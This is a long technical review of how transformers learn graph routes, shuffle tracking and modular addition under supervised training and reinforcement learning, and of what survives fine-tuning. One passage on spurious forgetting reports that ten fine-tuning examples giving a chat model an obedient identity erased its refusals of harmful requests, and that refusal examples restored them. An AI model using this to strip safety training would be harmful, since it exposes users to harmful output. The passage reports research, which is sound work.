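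New routes often involve pairs that never occur in training, and the theorem does not determine the output for those pairs. *ALPINE* partly explains how models handle them. Even if no training path to 9 passes through 4, M[4, 6] is high, because the step from 4 to 6 occurs on paths to other targets. But every training path to 9 lowers V[9, 6], because 6 is never the next node on any of them. In the trained models, the V weights were about as low for routes that existed but never appeared in training as for routes that did not exist. Accuracy was usually much lower when neither the source nor any of its neighbours had appeared partway along a training path to the target, even in models with six layers and six heads.

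In the *ALPINE* proof, each node has a fixed vector unrelated to all the others. This rules out the geometric memory that Noroozizadeh and colleagues found, so the proof doesn't show that next-token prediction can never teach transitivity.

### Copying successful attempts

*Policy gradient* is the basis of most reinforcement learning for language models. The model generates a path u, and training makes its tokens more likely in proportion to the reward R:

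L = −R Σₘ log P(uₘ₊₁ | u₁, …, uₘ) + λ × penalty

The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model, which is the model after supervised training.

If R is 1 for a correct path and 0 for any other, and λ is zero, incorrect paths add nothing to the loss, which becomes the ordinary next-token loss on the correct paths the model has just generated. The theorem about frequencies therefore still applies, but the frequencies come from the model's own changing output. If the model goes from 4 to 6 and then reaches 9, that path enters its training data, and 6 becomes more likely next time. This can happen only if supervised training left 6 with a nonzero probability, so policy gradient benefits from an imperfect fit to the original data.

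*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) contains a similar proof for a task with short and long answers. The first round of reward training is equivalent to next-token prediction on data with a different mix of the two.

In the graph experiment, further supervised training on the original paths steadily lowered accuracy on the test pairs, while policy gradient raised it. This fits the explanation, but it isn't a fair test of the two methods, because the supervised model kept training on the same ten paths per pair while the policy gradient model received new ones. A better control would give supervised training as many new correct paths.

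The equivalence also doesn't cover every version of policy gradient. GRPO, a widely used method, compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. Answers below the average get a negative weight, so training makes them less likely. Supervised training on correct paths doesn't use negative weights.

### Why the routes become less varied

Without the penalty, policy gradient reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training pairs, but the number of different correct paths kept falling until the model produced only one for each pair. Wang and colleagues counted them by sampling 100 paths per pair. They also prove that once the model stops making mistakes, its probabilities should not, on average, move closer to an even spread over the correct next nodes.

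This happens by chance. Suppose two next nodes are correct and equally likely, and one comes up six times in ten samples. Each node's score changes by the step size times the difference between its actual and expected counts. With a step size of 0.1, one score rises by 0.1 and the other falls by 0.1, which changes the probabilities to 0.55 and 0.45. In the next ten samples, the expected counts are 5.5 and 4.5, so on average the scores stay the same and the probabilities don't return to 0.5. These chance changes can add up until one node's probability is close to zero, and the model then hardly ever samples it again.

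As the variety disappeared, accuracy on the test pairs also began to fall. One likely reason is that a model that always takes the same route gets no further training at the nodes on other routes.

GRPO should not drift in quite this way, because if all the answers in a group are correct, none is above average and the group has no effect on the reward term. Yet large language models also lose variety under reward training. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) cites several studies in which reward training raised the share of problems that models solved in one attempt but could lower the share they solved at least once in many attempts. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss of variety to continued training on problems that the model can already solve.

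The KL penalty counteracts the loss of variety. With the penalty, training settles where each next node either has a probability of zero or follows

q(k) ∝ q_base(k) × exp(p(k) / λ)

Here p(k) is the probability that a path continuing with k is correct. Suppose the base model assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 to two correct nodes, from which it always reaches the target, and 0.2 to a wrong node. With λ = 1, these probabilities become about 0.69, 0.23 and 0.08. With λ = 0.1, they become 0.75, 0.25 and almost zero. In both cases, the correct nodes keep their original ratio of three to one.

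By this formula, a weak penalty could preserve variety with little loss of accuracy. But in the experiments, stronger penalties gave more varied routes and lower accuracy on the training pairs. A penalty also makes it harder to learn a correct move that the base model almost never chooses. When the researchers added new pairs to the reward training, a penalty of λ = 0.0001 gave the best balance between learning the new pairs and retaining the old ones.

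### Learning the value of each move

*Q-learning* trains the model to estimate how good each move is. A move's value should equal its immediate reward plus the value of the best move that can follow it. Wang and colleagues used the model's scores as the estimates:

L = Σₘ (zₘ(uₘ₊₁) − Rₘ − maxₖ zₘ₊₁(k))²

Rₘ is the reward for step m, and training treats the last term as a fixed target.

When the only reward came at the end of a fully correct path, accuracy fell to nearly zero. If the model moves from node 4 to node 8 when the two aren't connected, it gets no penalty at that step. Its scores for the next move depend only on node 8 and the target, so they can't reflect that the path is already invalid. Wang and colleagues prove that all moves except those straight to the target must then end up with the same score. The proof doesn't cover models that keep track of earlier mistakes.

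The remedy was to reward single steps, with +1 for reaching the target and −1 for any move without a connection. The scores then settle at

z(k) = A[current, k] + R[target, k] − 1

where A is 1 if the connection exists and R is 1 if k can reach the target. Every correct move has a value of 1, so the routes stay varied.

This loss can also teach transitivity. Because 2 leads to 9, the move from 6 to 2 gains value, which raises the value of moving from 4 to 6. The model can thus join path segments that never occurred together in training. The loss makes a difference beyond exploration here, since Q-learning did about as well when it learned from paths generated by the unchanged base model.

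Q-learning with step rewards matched policy gradient on the training pairs and did much better on the test pairs. However, it also received more information, because its rewards showed whether each connection existed, while policy gradient's rewards showed only whether the whole path was correct. A fair comparison would give both methods the same rewards.

The test pairs may also be partly familiar from training, because a path from another source to the same target could have passed through the test source. The proof for Q-learning assumes that training keeps returning to every combination of target, current node and next node, which includes every situation in the test. The experiments therefore measure how much of the graph the model covers in training more than how it handles unfamiliar situations.

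### When the answer requires a longer computation

Most of these proofs assume that the output depends only on the target and the current node. The attention patterns support this for the small models. Attention went mainly to the target, with more than 95 per cent going there by the end of Q-learning. A two-layer model also attended mostly to the target and current nodes. But the assumption doesn't hold if each prompt contains a new graph, or if the model has to infer its position from a list of turns, as in Manhattan.

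In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied reward training with new graphs. The prompt lists the connections of two separate chains and a starting node, and the model writes out nodes until it reaches the end of either chain. It gets a reward only if it reaches the end of the starting node's chain. They proved that a simplified one-layer transformer with a slight initial tendency to move forward learns to follow the links one by one, provided that some examples start near the end of the chain.

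Without such easy examples, training time grows exponentially with chain length. On a long chain, an untrained model will almost certainly jump to an unrelated node at some point, and is then equally likely to finish on either chain, so the reward gives almost no information about which steps were good.

The researchers found the same pattern when they trained a language model with 3 billion weights on systems of equations. The model solved 52.9 per cent of new problems at the hardest level after training only on problems of that difficulty, and 96.2 per cent after training on a mixture of easy and hard ones. Frydenlund's path-star models needed easier examples for similar reasons, so reward training doesn't remove that requirement.

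*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a model exploring a hidden tree. The model sees only the nodes it visits and gets a reward for finding the goal. After training on trees one level deep and then two levels deep, a simplified transformer learns to try each branch and back up from dead ends, and this procedure also works on deeper trees. Reward can therefore teach a search procedure without example routes, at least with a suitable order of training.

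### Does supervised training memorise and reinforcement learning generalise?

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) made this claim about much larger models in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning). They trained a model with 11 billion weights on a card game and on navigation through city streets, then tested it under different rules. In the card game, the model has to combine four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In navigation, the test replaced compass directions such as "north" with relative ones such as "left".

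| Accuracy under the new rules | Before | After reinforcement learning | After supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The navigation figures are for single steps. The model had some supervised training before reinforcement learning, which Chu and colleagues found necessary to stabilise the format of its answers.

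The fall from 80.8 to 1.3 per cent in navigation may have happened because the model ignored the new instructions, not because it lost its spatial ability. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the failure on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. They then gave models the new instructions but scored the answers by the old rules. The models usually did about as well as on the original task, so they could still solve the puzzles but ignored instructions that had never varied in training. When they were trained on examples that each used random words for the four directions, the models learned to follow new instructions. Lin and colleagues did not test the navigation task.

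Harder puzzles also required examples with written-out reasoning. With both changes, supervised training matched or exceeded reinforcement learning.

The length of training also affects how well models do outside the subject they were trained on. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on long solutions to mathematics problems and found that performance in other subjects often fell at first, then rose above its starting level. With the same number of weight updates, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave a score of 59.9 per cent on difficult science questions, compared with 46.8 per cent for one pass through 20,000. Weaker models gained little or got worse.

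Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, ran something close to the control missing from the graph experiment. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on mathematics and tested it on other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8, but it used eight attempts per problem, while supervised training normally gets one correct solution. When the researchers matched the number of correct solutions at about 39,000, supervised training scored close to reinforcement learning. The equivalence for policy gradient would lead us to expect this.

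Supervised training matched reinforcement learning once about 98,000 incorrect attempts were added to its data, although a simple policy gradient method would ignore those attempts. Hou and colleagues suggest that the incorrect attempts still contain useful steps. Supervised training on the best data set outperformed reinforcement learning, but 90 per cent of the examples in that set came from a model already trained by reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues also took their written-out reasoning from such a model. These results show that supervised training can pass on what reinforcement learning found, but not that supervised training could have found it alone.

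The claim that training by reward teaches more than copying routes is too broad as a claim about losses, but reinforcement learning does have a practical advantage because it produces suitable data during training. For example, *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) reports better results on several tests of combining familiar parts in new ways, even with a simple right-or-wrong reward.

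### Better routes and better maps

Wang and colleagues also looked at the stored connections using Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks. They treated the 73 possible arrangements of four blocks as the nodes of a graph and the legal moves as its connections. They trained on 50,000 paths covering all pairs of arrangements, so this experiment doesn't test new routes.

After supervised training, the weights for some rare connections were low, although every connection had appeared in the data. Policy gradient improved these weights, and Q-learning recovered nearly all of the connections. This is direct evidence that the model changed internally, but the low weights don't necessarily mean that the supervised model had failed to learn the rare connections, because a model that reproduces the frequencies in its data should give rare moves low scores.

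We would learn even less from accuracy alone. After policy gradient has removed all variety in its routes, a model can be right on every training pair while using only one route for each, and those routes may require only some of the graph's connections. Ran-Milo and colleagues also prove that a model can earn almost the full reward by wandering back and forth along the correct chain until it happens to reach the end.

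Reward training may also improve routes without improving the map. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compared the internal features of language models before and after supervised training and reinforcement learning. Supervised training added many new features, while reinforcement learning added few and left most of the original ones intact. If the same holds for navigation, a reward-trained model might find better routes mainly by making better use of the map it already had.

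## Can one objective lead to different algorithms?

The training objective doesn't fully determine the algorithm a model learns. Li and colleagues found that, on their shuffling task, two models trained on the same data with the same loss could learn different algorithms even when only the order of the examples differed.

Each sequence lists 100 rearrangements of three or five objects, and the model has to give the current order after each one. The loss is the cross-entropy on all 100 answers. Most experiments started from Pythia-160M, an openly available 12-layer language model already trained on ordinary text. The researchers chose this task because many other tracking problems, such as evaluating logical expressions, can be rewritten as tracking five objects.

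### Two ways to track a shuffle

Take five objects in the order ABCDE and four rearrangements:

| Step | Rearrangement | New order | Swaps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swap the first two objects | BACDE | 1 |
| 2 | Swap the second and third | BCADE | 1 |
| 3 | Move the first object to the end | CADEB | 4 |
| 4 | Swap the last two | CADBE | 1 |

A transformer that followed the table row by row would need another layer for each step, so 12 layers would not be enough for 100 steps. The *associative algorithm* avoids this by combining neighbouring steps first:

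1. One layer combines steps 1 and 2 into "move the first object to third place", and steps 3 and 4 into "move the first object to fourth place".
2. The next layer combines these two results. Applied to ABCDE, the first gives BCADE and the second then gives CADBE.

The model can combine steps 3 and 4 before it has computed the order they will apply to. The number of steps it combines doubles with each layer, so seven layers are enough for 100 steps. Unlike the random-walk model of Manhattan, this algorithm doesn't carry the current state forward from step to step.

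The *parity-associative algorithm* starts with a shortcut. A rearrangement is odd if it takes an odd number of swaps and even otherwise:

1. Early layers count the odd rearrangements. Steps 1, 2 and 4 are odd, which makes three, so the final order must be odd. This rules out 60 of the 120 possible orders.
2. Later layers work out the rest by combining steps as before. For example, they might narrow the answer to CADBE or CADEB, which differ by one swap. Only CADBE is odd, so it is the answer.

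In the second stage, the model also needs the parity of the first half to combine the two halves correctly. For example, if all it has is that the first two steps lead to BCADE or BCAED, moving the first object to fourth place could give either CADBE or CAEBD. This need for parity may be one reason Li and colleagues found the stage brittle. They don't specify how models represent "the rest", and with three objects, different models paired the orders differently.

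### Telling the algorithms apart

To identify the algorithm, the researchers ran each sequence twice, changing the first step the second time. They then copied the hidden states of the first few tokens from the original run into the altered one and checked whether this restored the original answer.

In the four-step example, the experimenter needs to copy only the first token at the input. After one layer of the associative algorithm, the experimenter has to copy the first two tokens, because the second now contains the combined result of steps 1 and 2. After two layers, the experimenter has to copy all four tokens, because the last one contains the result of all four steps.

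The parity-associative algorithm gives the same pattern if both versions of the first step have the same parity. If their parities differ, copying only part of the sequence no longer works fully once the early layers have computed the parity. The model may recover other information about the original order, but its answer still has the wrong parity.

| Test | Associative | Parity-associative |
|---|---|---|
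| Patching, same parity | Required length doubles with each layer | Required length doubles with each layer |
| Patching, different parity | Required length doubles with each layer | Whole sequence required after the early layers |
| Probe for the order | Share of readable positions roughly doubles with each layer | Share of readable positions roughly doubles with each layer |
| Probe for parity | Works only at the last layer, or not at all | Works from an early layer |
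| Highest parity-head score, five objects | 5.9% | 83.6% |

The last row measures how consistently an attention head focuses on odd rearrangements, as the share of sequence lengths at which it gives significantly more attention to them than to even ones.

These results rule out step-by-step tracking and fit the two proposed algorithms well. But Li and colleagues point out that a model could show the right signature and still differ from the idealised algorithm in its details.

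### How often each algorithm appears

The researchers compared GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes, with up to 12 different orders of the training data. They counted how many models learned each algorithm when the task had three objects. GPT-2 models split roughly evenly between the algorithms, whether or not they had first learned from text. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had first learned from text and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights. Model size made little difference.

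The two architectures differ in several ways, including how they encode positions and whether attention and the MLP run in parallel, so we can't tell which difference matters. The counts also come from a quicker test than full patching and probing. After 10,000 training steps, the researchers checked whether a model could predict parity on longer sequences than those where it could predict the exact order.

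Both kinds of model were almost perfect up to a certain sequence length, usually close to the length used in training, and failed abruptly beyond it. In associative models, accuracy on parity and on the exact order fell below 98 per cent at the same length, while in parity-associative models parity stayed accurate at longer lengths than the exact order did. Associative models generally handled longer sequences, learned faster and reached a lower loss.

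In a smaller experiment, researchers trained five GPT-2 models on sequences of 10, 25, 50 and finally 100 steps. All five were perfect at 25 steps, but only two could already handle 50 steps when training moved to that length. Those two had learned the associative algorithm, and the other three had learned the parity-associative one.

### Steering by an earlier task

Li and colleagues could also influence which algorithm a model learned by giving it another task first:

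| Earlier training | GPT-2 | Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| None | About half each | Mostly parity-associative |
| Ordinary text | About half each | Mostly associative |
| Documents with topics | Associative | Associative |
| Predicting parity | Parity-associative | Parity-associative |
| Random tokens | No clear change | No clear change |

The documents with topics contained only the six rearrangements of three objects. Each document mixed four topics that favoured different rearrangements, so a model could predict the next token better by inferring the topics. It isn't clear why these documents led to the associative algorithm, since inferring topics mainly requires counting tokens, and a model can also find parity by counting. A second set of topics had the same effect but random tokens had none, so practice with the same vocabulary doesn't explain the effect.

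Pythia models pretrained on text would normally learn the associative algorithm, but training on parity led even these models to learn a different one. The final task and its loss were the same in all these cases.

### Models that stop at parity

*Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) helps explain why parity is such a common shortcut. If you know which rearrangements occurred but not their order, and there were at least three, parity is the only information about the result that you can always recover.

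Many of their small transformers, trained from random weights, never got much further than the parity stage. In one run with four objects, the model could track the exact order for only nine steps, even after five million weight updates. Between steps 17 and 100, it got the parity right 99.67 per cent of the time. When the parity was right, the exact order was also right 8.28 per cent of the time, close to the one in twelve expected from guessing among orders of that parity. With five objects, all five runs of a four-layer transformer ended at the parity stage.

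Tracking the exact order of the objects gives a much lower loss than tracking only its parity. With five objects, a model that guesses uniformly at random has a loss of log₂ 120, or about 6.9 bits, per answer. Tracking parity reduces this only to log₂ 60, or about 5.9 bits, while tracking the exact order reduces it to zero. Zhang and Li found that training signals from different examples largely cancel out when a model can't distinguish orders of the same parity, but their interventions did not establish whether this stops the model from improving.

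Recurrent networks with about the same number of weights learned differently. One LSTM learned to track five objects exactly with no observed parity stage, and two of three GRUs, another type of recurrent network, did so after a parity stage. The architecture therefore affects both which partial solutions a model finds and whether it moves beyond them.

These algorithms may not be typical of how language models follow events in text. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested models on descriptions of boxes whose contents change and found no sign that the models process the changes one after another through their layers.

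### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition, or addition on a clock face, provides a second test. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers on a version with 59 numbers and reported two different circuits. Both give each number a vector on a circle. The Clock adds the two angles, while the Pizza averages the two vectors and works out which slice of the circle contains the midpoint. They score a possible answer c to a + b as follows:

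Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. The Pizza's extra factor is zero if a and b are opposite each other, as 1 and 7 are on a 12-hour clock, because their midpoint is then the centre of the circle. Networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings.

Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention from uniform weights to ordinary learned attention. Networks with weak attention tended to learn the Pizza algorithm, while those with strong attention tended to learn the Clock. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the Clock. But only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy had circular vectors, so many must have used some other algorithm.

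In a later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) question whether the two circuits are really different. They describe both as versions of one algorithm, in which each circle narrows the answer to a set of candidates and several circles together single out the right one.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and conclude that the Clock doesn't arise in practice. They examined hundreds of networks and reanalysed a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Its first layer arranged the inputs in the same disc as a Pizza network's, with more than 99 per cent of the variation in two dimensions. A network without attention that received the two vectors side by side, rather than added together, formed a doughnut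 shape instead.

This revision assumes that each neuron responds to the inputs in simple waves of a single frequency, so it may not cover the networks without circular vectors. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that training doesn't always produce such waves, even in a single neuron. Still, the Clock and Pizza are now much weaker evidence for separate algorithms than they first seemed. The shuffled objects provide stronger evidence because the two algorithms learned there also fail in different ways on long sequences.

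### Similar losses, different abilities

Chance can matter a great deal even when nobody has identified separate algorithms. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers on statements about the relative positions of 5,175 cities. The models differed only in their starting weights and data order, and their final losses were within 5 per cent of each other.

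The researchers then fine-tuned every model to calculate the angle between two lines joining pairs of cities. Each training example used cities either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and the test examples mixed the two groups. The models' best accuracies ranged from 7 to 50 per cent. Yang and Park trace this variation to differences in how the models represent the cities.

The original loss was little help in finding the models that did best on the new task. Only 2 of the 27 models with the lowest losses were among the top 15, about what chance would give. The researchers also trained new models by pairing the starting weights of each of ten models with the data orders of the others. Neither the weights nor the data order of a good model reliably produced another good one, so success depended on the combination.

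*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) also found that starting weights and data order mattered about equally. Neither affected accuracy on familiar kinds of input, but in extreme cases, changing either one shifted accuracy on unfamiliar inputs by more than 90 percentage points.

### What the objective leaves open

One objective can lead to different algorithms because two algorithms that make the same predictions on the training data have the same loss, even if they behave differently on other inputs. Which one a model learns then depends on its architecture, its starting weights, the order of the examples and any earlier training. Even when one algorithm has a much lower loss, a model may not learn it, because training can stall at a poor solution, as it did in the transformers that learned only parity.

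This makes single comparisons between objectives risky. The random-walk and shortest-route models on the 4×4 grid both use the GPT-2 architecture, and GPT-2 models that learned to track three objects split about evenly between two algorithms. Part of the difference between the grid models could be due to chance unless several runs of each show the same contrast. The Manhattan result is more reliable because separately trained random-walk models of different sizes all developed accurate maps.

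## What does a model keep when it is fine-tuned on different contexts?

An earlier task can influence which algorithm a model learns later, as Li and colleagues showed by teaching models parity before shuffles. In a similar case from the grid experiment, Baumgartner and colleagues fine-tuned their shortest-route model to find routes from random walks. The resulting model, SP-RW, found far more routes than its parent but still depended on the recorded moves throughout the network. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning changed how the model represents places and left its path-dependent algorithm intact. Their conclusion about the algorithm depends on comparisons they did not make.

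### The route model after fine-tuning

Each training prompt for SP-RW contains a random walk of 10 to 50 steps, followed by a start and a goal. The task and the loss mask are the same as in the parent's training. Fine-tuning ran for 20 epochs on a million examples, at a tenth of the original learning rate. With 128 examples per batch, that is about 156,000 weight updates, three times as many as in the parent's training. The learning rate largely sets the size of each update, so fine-tuning could move the weights about a third as far in total as the parent's training could.

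| Routes found | Parent | SP-RW |
|---|---|---|
| 4×4 grid, walks of 10–50 steps | 0%, except with 16-place walks | Above 97% |
| 5×5 grid, neighbouring places | 83% | 95% |
| 5×5 grid, edge to opposite edge | 3.6% | 78% |
| 5×5 grid, 7 or 8 moves apart | 0% | 28.6% |

On average, SP-RW finds 42.2 per cent of routes on 5×5 grids and 17.4 per cent on 6×6 grids.

SP-RW usually finds edge-to-edge routes, although they never occur on the 4×4 training grids. Its parent fails on these routes despite having the same goal-directed task and the same mask. The narrow set of walks and their fixed length therefore explain the parent's failure better than the goal or the mask does.

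The score above 97 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because fine-tuning on random walks brought back the copying shortcut that the parent's Hamiltonian walks had ruled out. The researchers also made each walk visit every place on every possible shortest route. Since a 10-step walk can visit at most 11 places, short walks mostly come with short routes.

SP-RW also represents places differently from its parent, which gives mirrored places almost the same representation. In SP-RW's early layers, the hidden states form a noisy grid, much like those of the random-walk model, but the grid never becomes sharp and collapses into columns by layer 12. Some of the difference between SP-RW and its parent may come from the prompts rather than the weights. The researchers averaged a place's hidden states over all its visits in a walk, which smooths out noise in a random walk but has no effect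 in a Hamiltonian walk, where each place appears once. Running both models on the same walks would show how much fine-tuning contributed.

When the researchers erased the past directions, SP-RW's accuracy recovered only gradually from layer to layer, as its parent's had.

### Did the old algorithm survive?

Fine-tuning can erase an old ability, or leave it in the weights but stop the model from using it. The model can also keep using the old mechanism with new representations, as Baumgartner and colleagues conclude SP-RW does. Two similar ablation curves can't establish this, because they show only how long a model needs the recorded moves, and different algorithms could need them for the same length of time.

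As with the parent, the task of finding routes might produce a gradual curve whatever algorithm the model uses. To test this, researchers could train a new model from scratch on SP-RW's data. If its accuracy also recovered gradually, SP-RW's curve would not be evidence of what it inherited. If its accuracy jumped at one layer, as the random-walk model's did, SP-RW's gradual curve would probably be due to its earlier training. Researchers would need several training runs of each model to allow for chance.

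The opposite experiment would start from the random-walk model and fine-tune it on routes. If the model still stopped depending on the directions at layer 8, it would have kept its stored positions after the change of task, and it could presumably use them to find routes. If it came to depend on the directions in every layer, then finding routes, or the loss mask used with that task, would favour path-dependent computation even in a model that starts with a map. Repeating the experiment with the walk included in the loss would separate the effect of the task from that of the mask.

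Lin (2024), in *Fine-tuned network relies on generic representation to solve unseen cognitive task*, compared a fine-tuned GPT-2 with one trained from scratch on a different problem, a decision task from neuroscience. The fine-tuned model relied heavily on its pretrained representations, especially in later layers, while the model trained from scratch developed different and more specialised mechanisms. A task therefore doesn't always determine the mechanism, so the missing control for SP-RW, a model trained from scratch, might or might not learn the same mechanism as the fine-tuned model.

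A more direct test is to copy internal states from one model into another, using a form of activation patching introduced in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024). On a task that requires tracking entities in a text, the paper found that the base model's circuit (the components that perform the task) was still present in three fine-tuned models and had the same function, with some components added. The same method could copy hidden states from the parent grid model into SP-RW on 16-place walks, which the parent can handle. If SP-RW's answers followed the copied states, the two models would share more than a similar curve.

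### A thin layer over an intact ability

In the grid models, nobody knows exactly what the old algorithm was. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* by choosing what the models learned before fine-tuning. They trained small transformers on strings from an artificial grammar, and one of the tasks was to count how often a given letter occurs. They then fine-tuned the models to count only the letter b.

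In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a. A model could therefore learn to count b, or it could go on counting a and add one:

answer = g(f(string)), where f counts a and g adds 1

Jain and colleagues call g a *wrapper*. The model's answers change, but the old ability f is still there underneath.

Which option a model learned depended on its earlier training. If only 0.1 per cent of the original counting examples had asked for b, the fine-tuned model did well only on strings with the extra b. If more of those examples had asked for b, the model learned to count it properly, even when most, but not all, of the fine-tuning strings followed the pattern.

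The best evidence for the wrapper comes from removing neurons. After fine-tuning at a hundredth of the original learning rate, removing between 5 and 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count a's and made the model worse at the new task. Removing neurons could hardly create the ability to count, so it must have survived fine-tuning. Linear probes also recovered the number of a's from the fine-tuned models in most settings.

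The researchers then trained the fine-tuned models on the original task again. Models that had often counted b before fine-tuning recovered the old ability within 100 to 1,000 steps, while models that had rarely counted b needed about 3,000. A comparison model that had learned to count b but not a needed 4,500 steps and succeeded only at the higher learning rate. The difference between 3,000 and 4,500 steps is modest, so for the models with a wrapper, the results of removing neurons are better evidence than the speed of recovery.

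In a second experiment, Jain and colleagues took models that write children's stories, fine-tuned them to avoid plot twists, and then trained them to write twists again. With one fine-tuning method, 12 per cent of stories had a twist before this retraining, 56 per cent after 30 steps and 69 per cent after 300. A control model whose original training included no twists also started at 12 per cent, but reached only 31 and 44 per cent. However, nearly all the percentages in these results are multiples of one sixteenth. If each comes from 16 stories, the gap after 30 steps is nine stories against five, which could easily be chance. The loss is more convincing, because it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control models never reached.

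*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) describes a similar recovery in language models fine-tuned on corrupted examples of a task in which the model must name the person who receives something. The damage was limited to certain attention heads, and the original mechanisms returned after a few epochs of training on correct examples.

Fine-tuning does not always produce a wrapper. When Jain and colleagues raised the fine-tuning learning rate to a tenth of the original, probes recovered the old count less accurately in models that had rarely counted b. SP-RW was also fine-tuned at a tenth of the original rate, and for a long time, so we can't assume that the changes were small. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) describes a case in which fine-tuning had to change the mechanism because the original training had made the model ignore features that the new data required.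 High learning rates can also force a change, but they are likely to distort the old features so much that the original training is of little use.

### Forgetting as a changed guess about the task

Jain and colleagues' models knew which task to do because a marker at the start of each string named it. Ordinary prompts are less clear, and a model has to infer the task from them. We can write its answer as a weighted average over possible tasks T:

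P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(T | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, T)

Suppose a model gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time when it has identified the old task, and that it assigns that task a probability of 90 per cent when given an old prompt. If no other task leads to the right answer, the model gives that answer with a probability of about 86 per cent. If fine-tuning lowers the task's probability to 10 per cent, the answer's probability falls to 9.5 per cent, even though the model is still as good at the old task when it has identified it.

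In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan used different prompts to restore capabilities that seemed lost, a result cited in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026). A prompt can't add anything to the weights, so those capabilities were never erased.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, measured how much knowledge survives when performance collapses. They trained a model on statements giving the birthdays, employers and other details of 100,000 invented people, then on questions about the same people, and finally on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 per cent.

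To find out whether the facts were gone, they retrained the model for one epoch on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. This could restore the model's ability to answer such questions but could not teach it the answers in the test. Accuracy returned to nearly 100 per cent when they did this within the first 150 steps of training on the new people, and to 96 per cent when they did it at the end. Almost all the apparent forgetting was therefore a failure to use knowledge that the model still had.

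Zheng and colleagues found the same pattern in a chat model's refusals. Ten training examples that gave the model a new, obedient identity lowered its safety score on harmful requests from 100 per cent to 0. Ten examples of refusals then raised it back to about 99 per cent.

They trace the collapse mainly to changes in the lowest layers. Freezing those layers while the model learned new tasks in sequence raised accuracy on the earlier tasks from 11 to 44 per cent. The other methods they tried that did not store old data reached at most 22 per cent. Freezing still falls far short of full recovery, so it must either miss part of the cause or restrict learning in some other way.

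### How old facts disappear and come back

Palit and colleagues found a case in which a model recovered the old facts without retraining on them. They split the possible answers to each question, such as the cities where people might live, into two groups. They first trained a small transformer on two sets of people, one with answers from each group, and then on new people whose answers all came from the second group. The model soon stopped giving the correct first-group answers. As it learned the new facts, it got many of them right again, but that number later slowly declined.

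A simple memory model explains the collapse. Each fact has a key, which contains a part μ shared by all facts and a part eᵢ of its own:

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ

Early in fine-tuning, the errors on the new facts all push the model towards the second group of answers. Because the keys share μ, this push also moves the hidden states of all the old facts in roughly the same direction, at a speed proportional to α.

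For example, suppose the model gives an old fact's correct answer, Lyon, a score of 6. Turin, another city in the first group, gets 4, and Boston, in the second group, gets 2. If the common shift adds 5 to Boston, its score of 7 beats Lyon's and the fact seems forgotten. But Lyon still beats Turin, so removing the shift restores the right answer. If fine-tuning also adds 3 to Turin for this one person, removing the common shift no longer restores the right answer, because Turin now has a score of 7.

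The recovery depends on normalization, which rescales each hidden state to a fixed length. A large common shift therefore shrinks the part of the hidden state that distinguishes one fact from another. At first this does no harm, because the model hasn't yet learned the individual new facts. Once it has, the shift makes them harder to tell apart, and training reduces it for both new and old facts.

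Palit and colleagues tested this in the transformer by separating the change in each old fact's scores into a common part c and an individual part v:

z(t) − z(0) = c(t) + v(t)

Subtracting c removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. With c alone, the model still showed a collapse and a recovery, but the collapse was shallower. When the new answers came from both groups, the errors had no common direction, and recall of the old facts declined only slowly.

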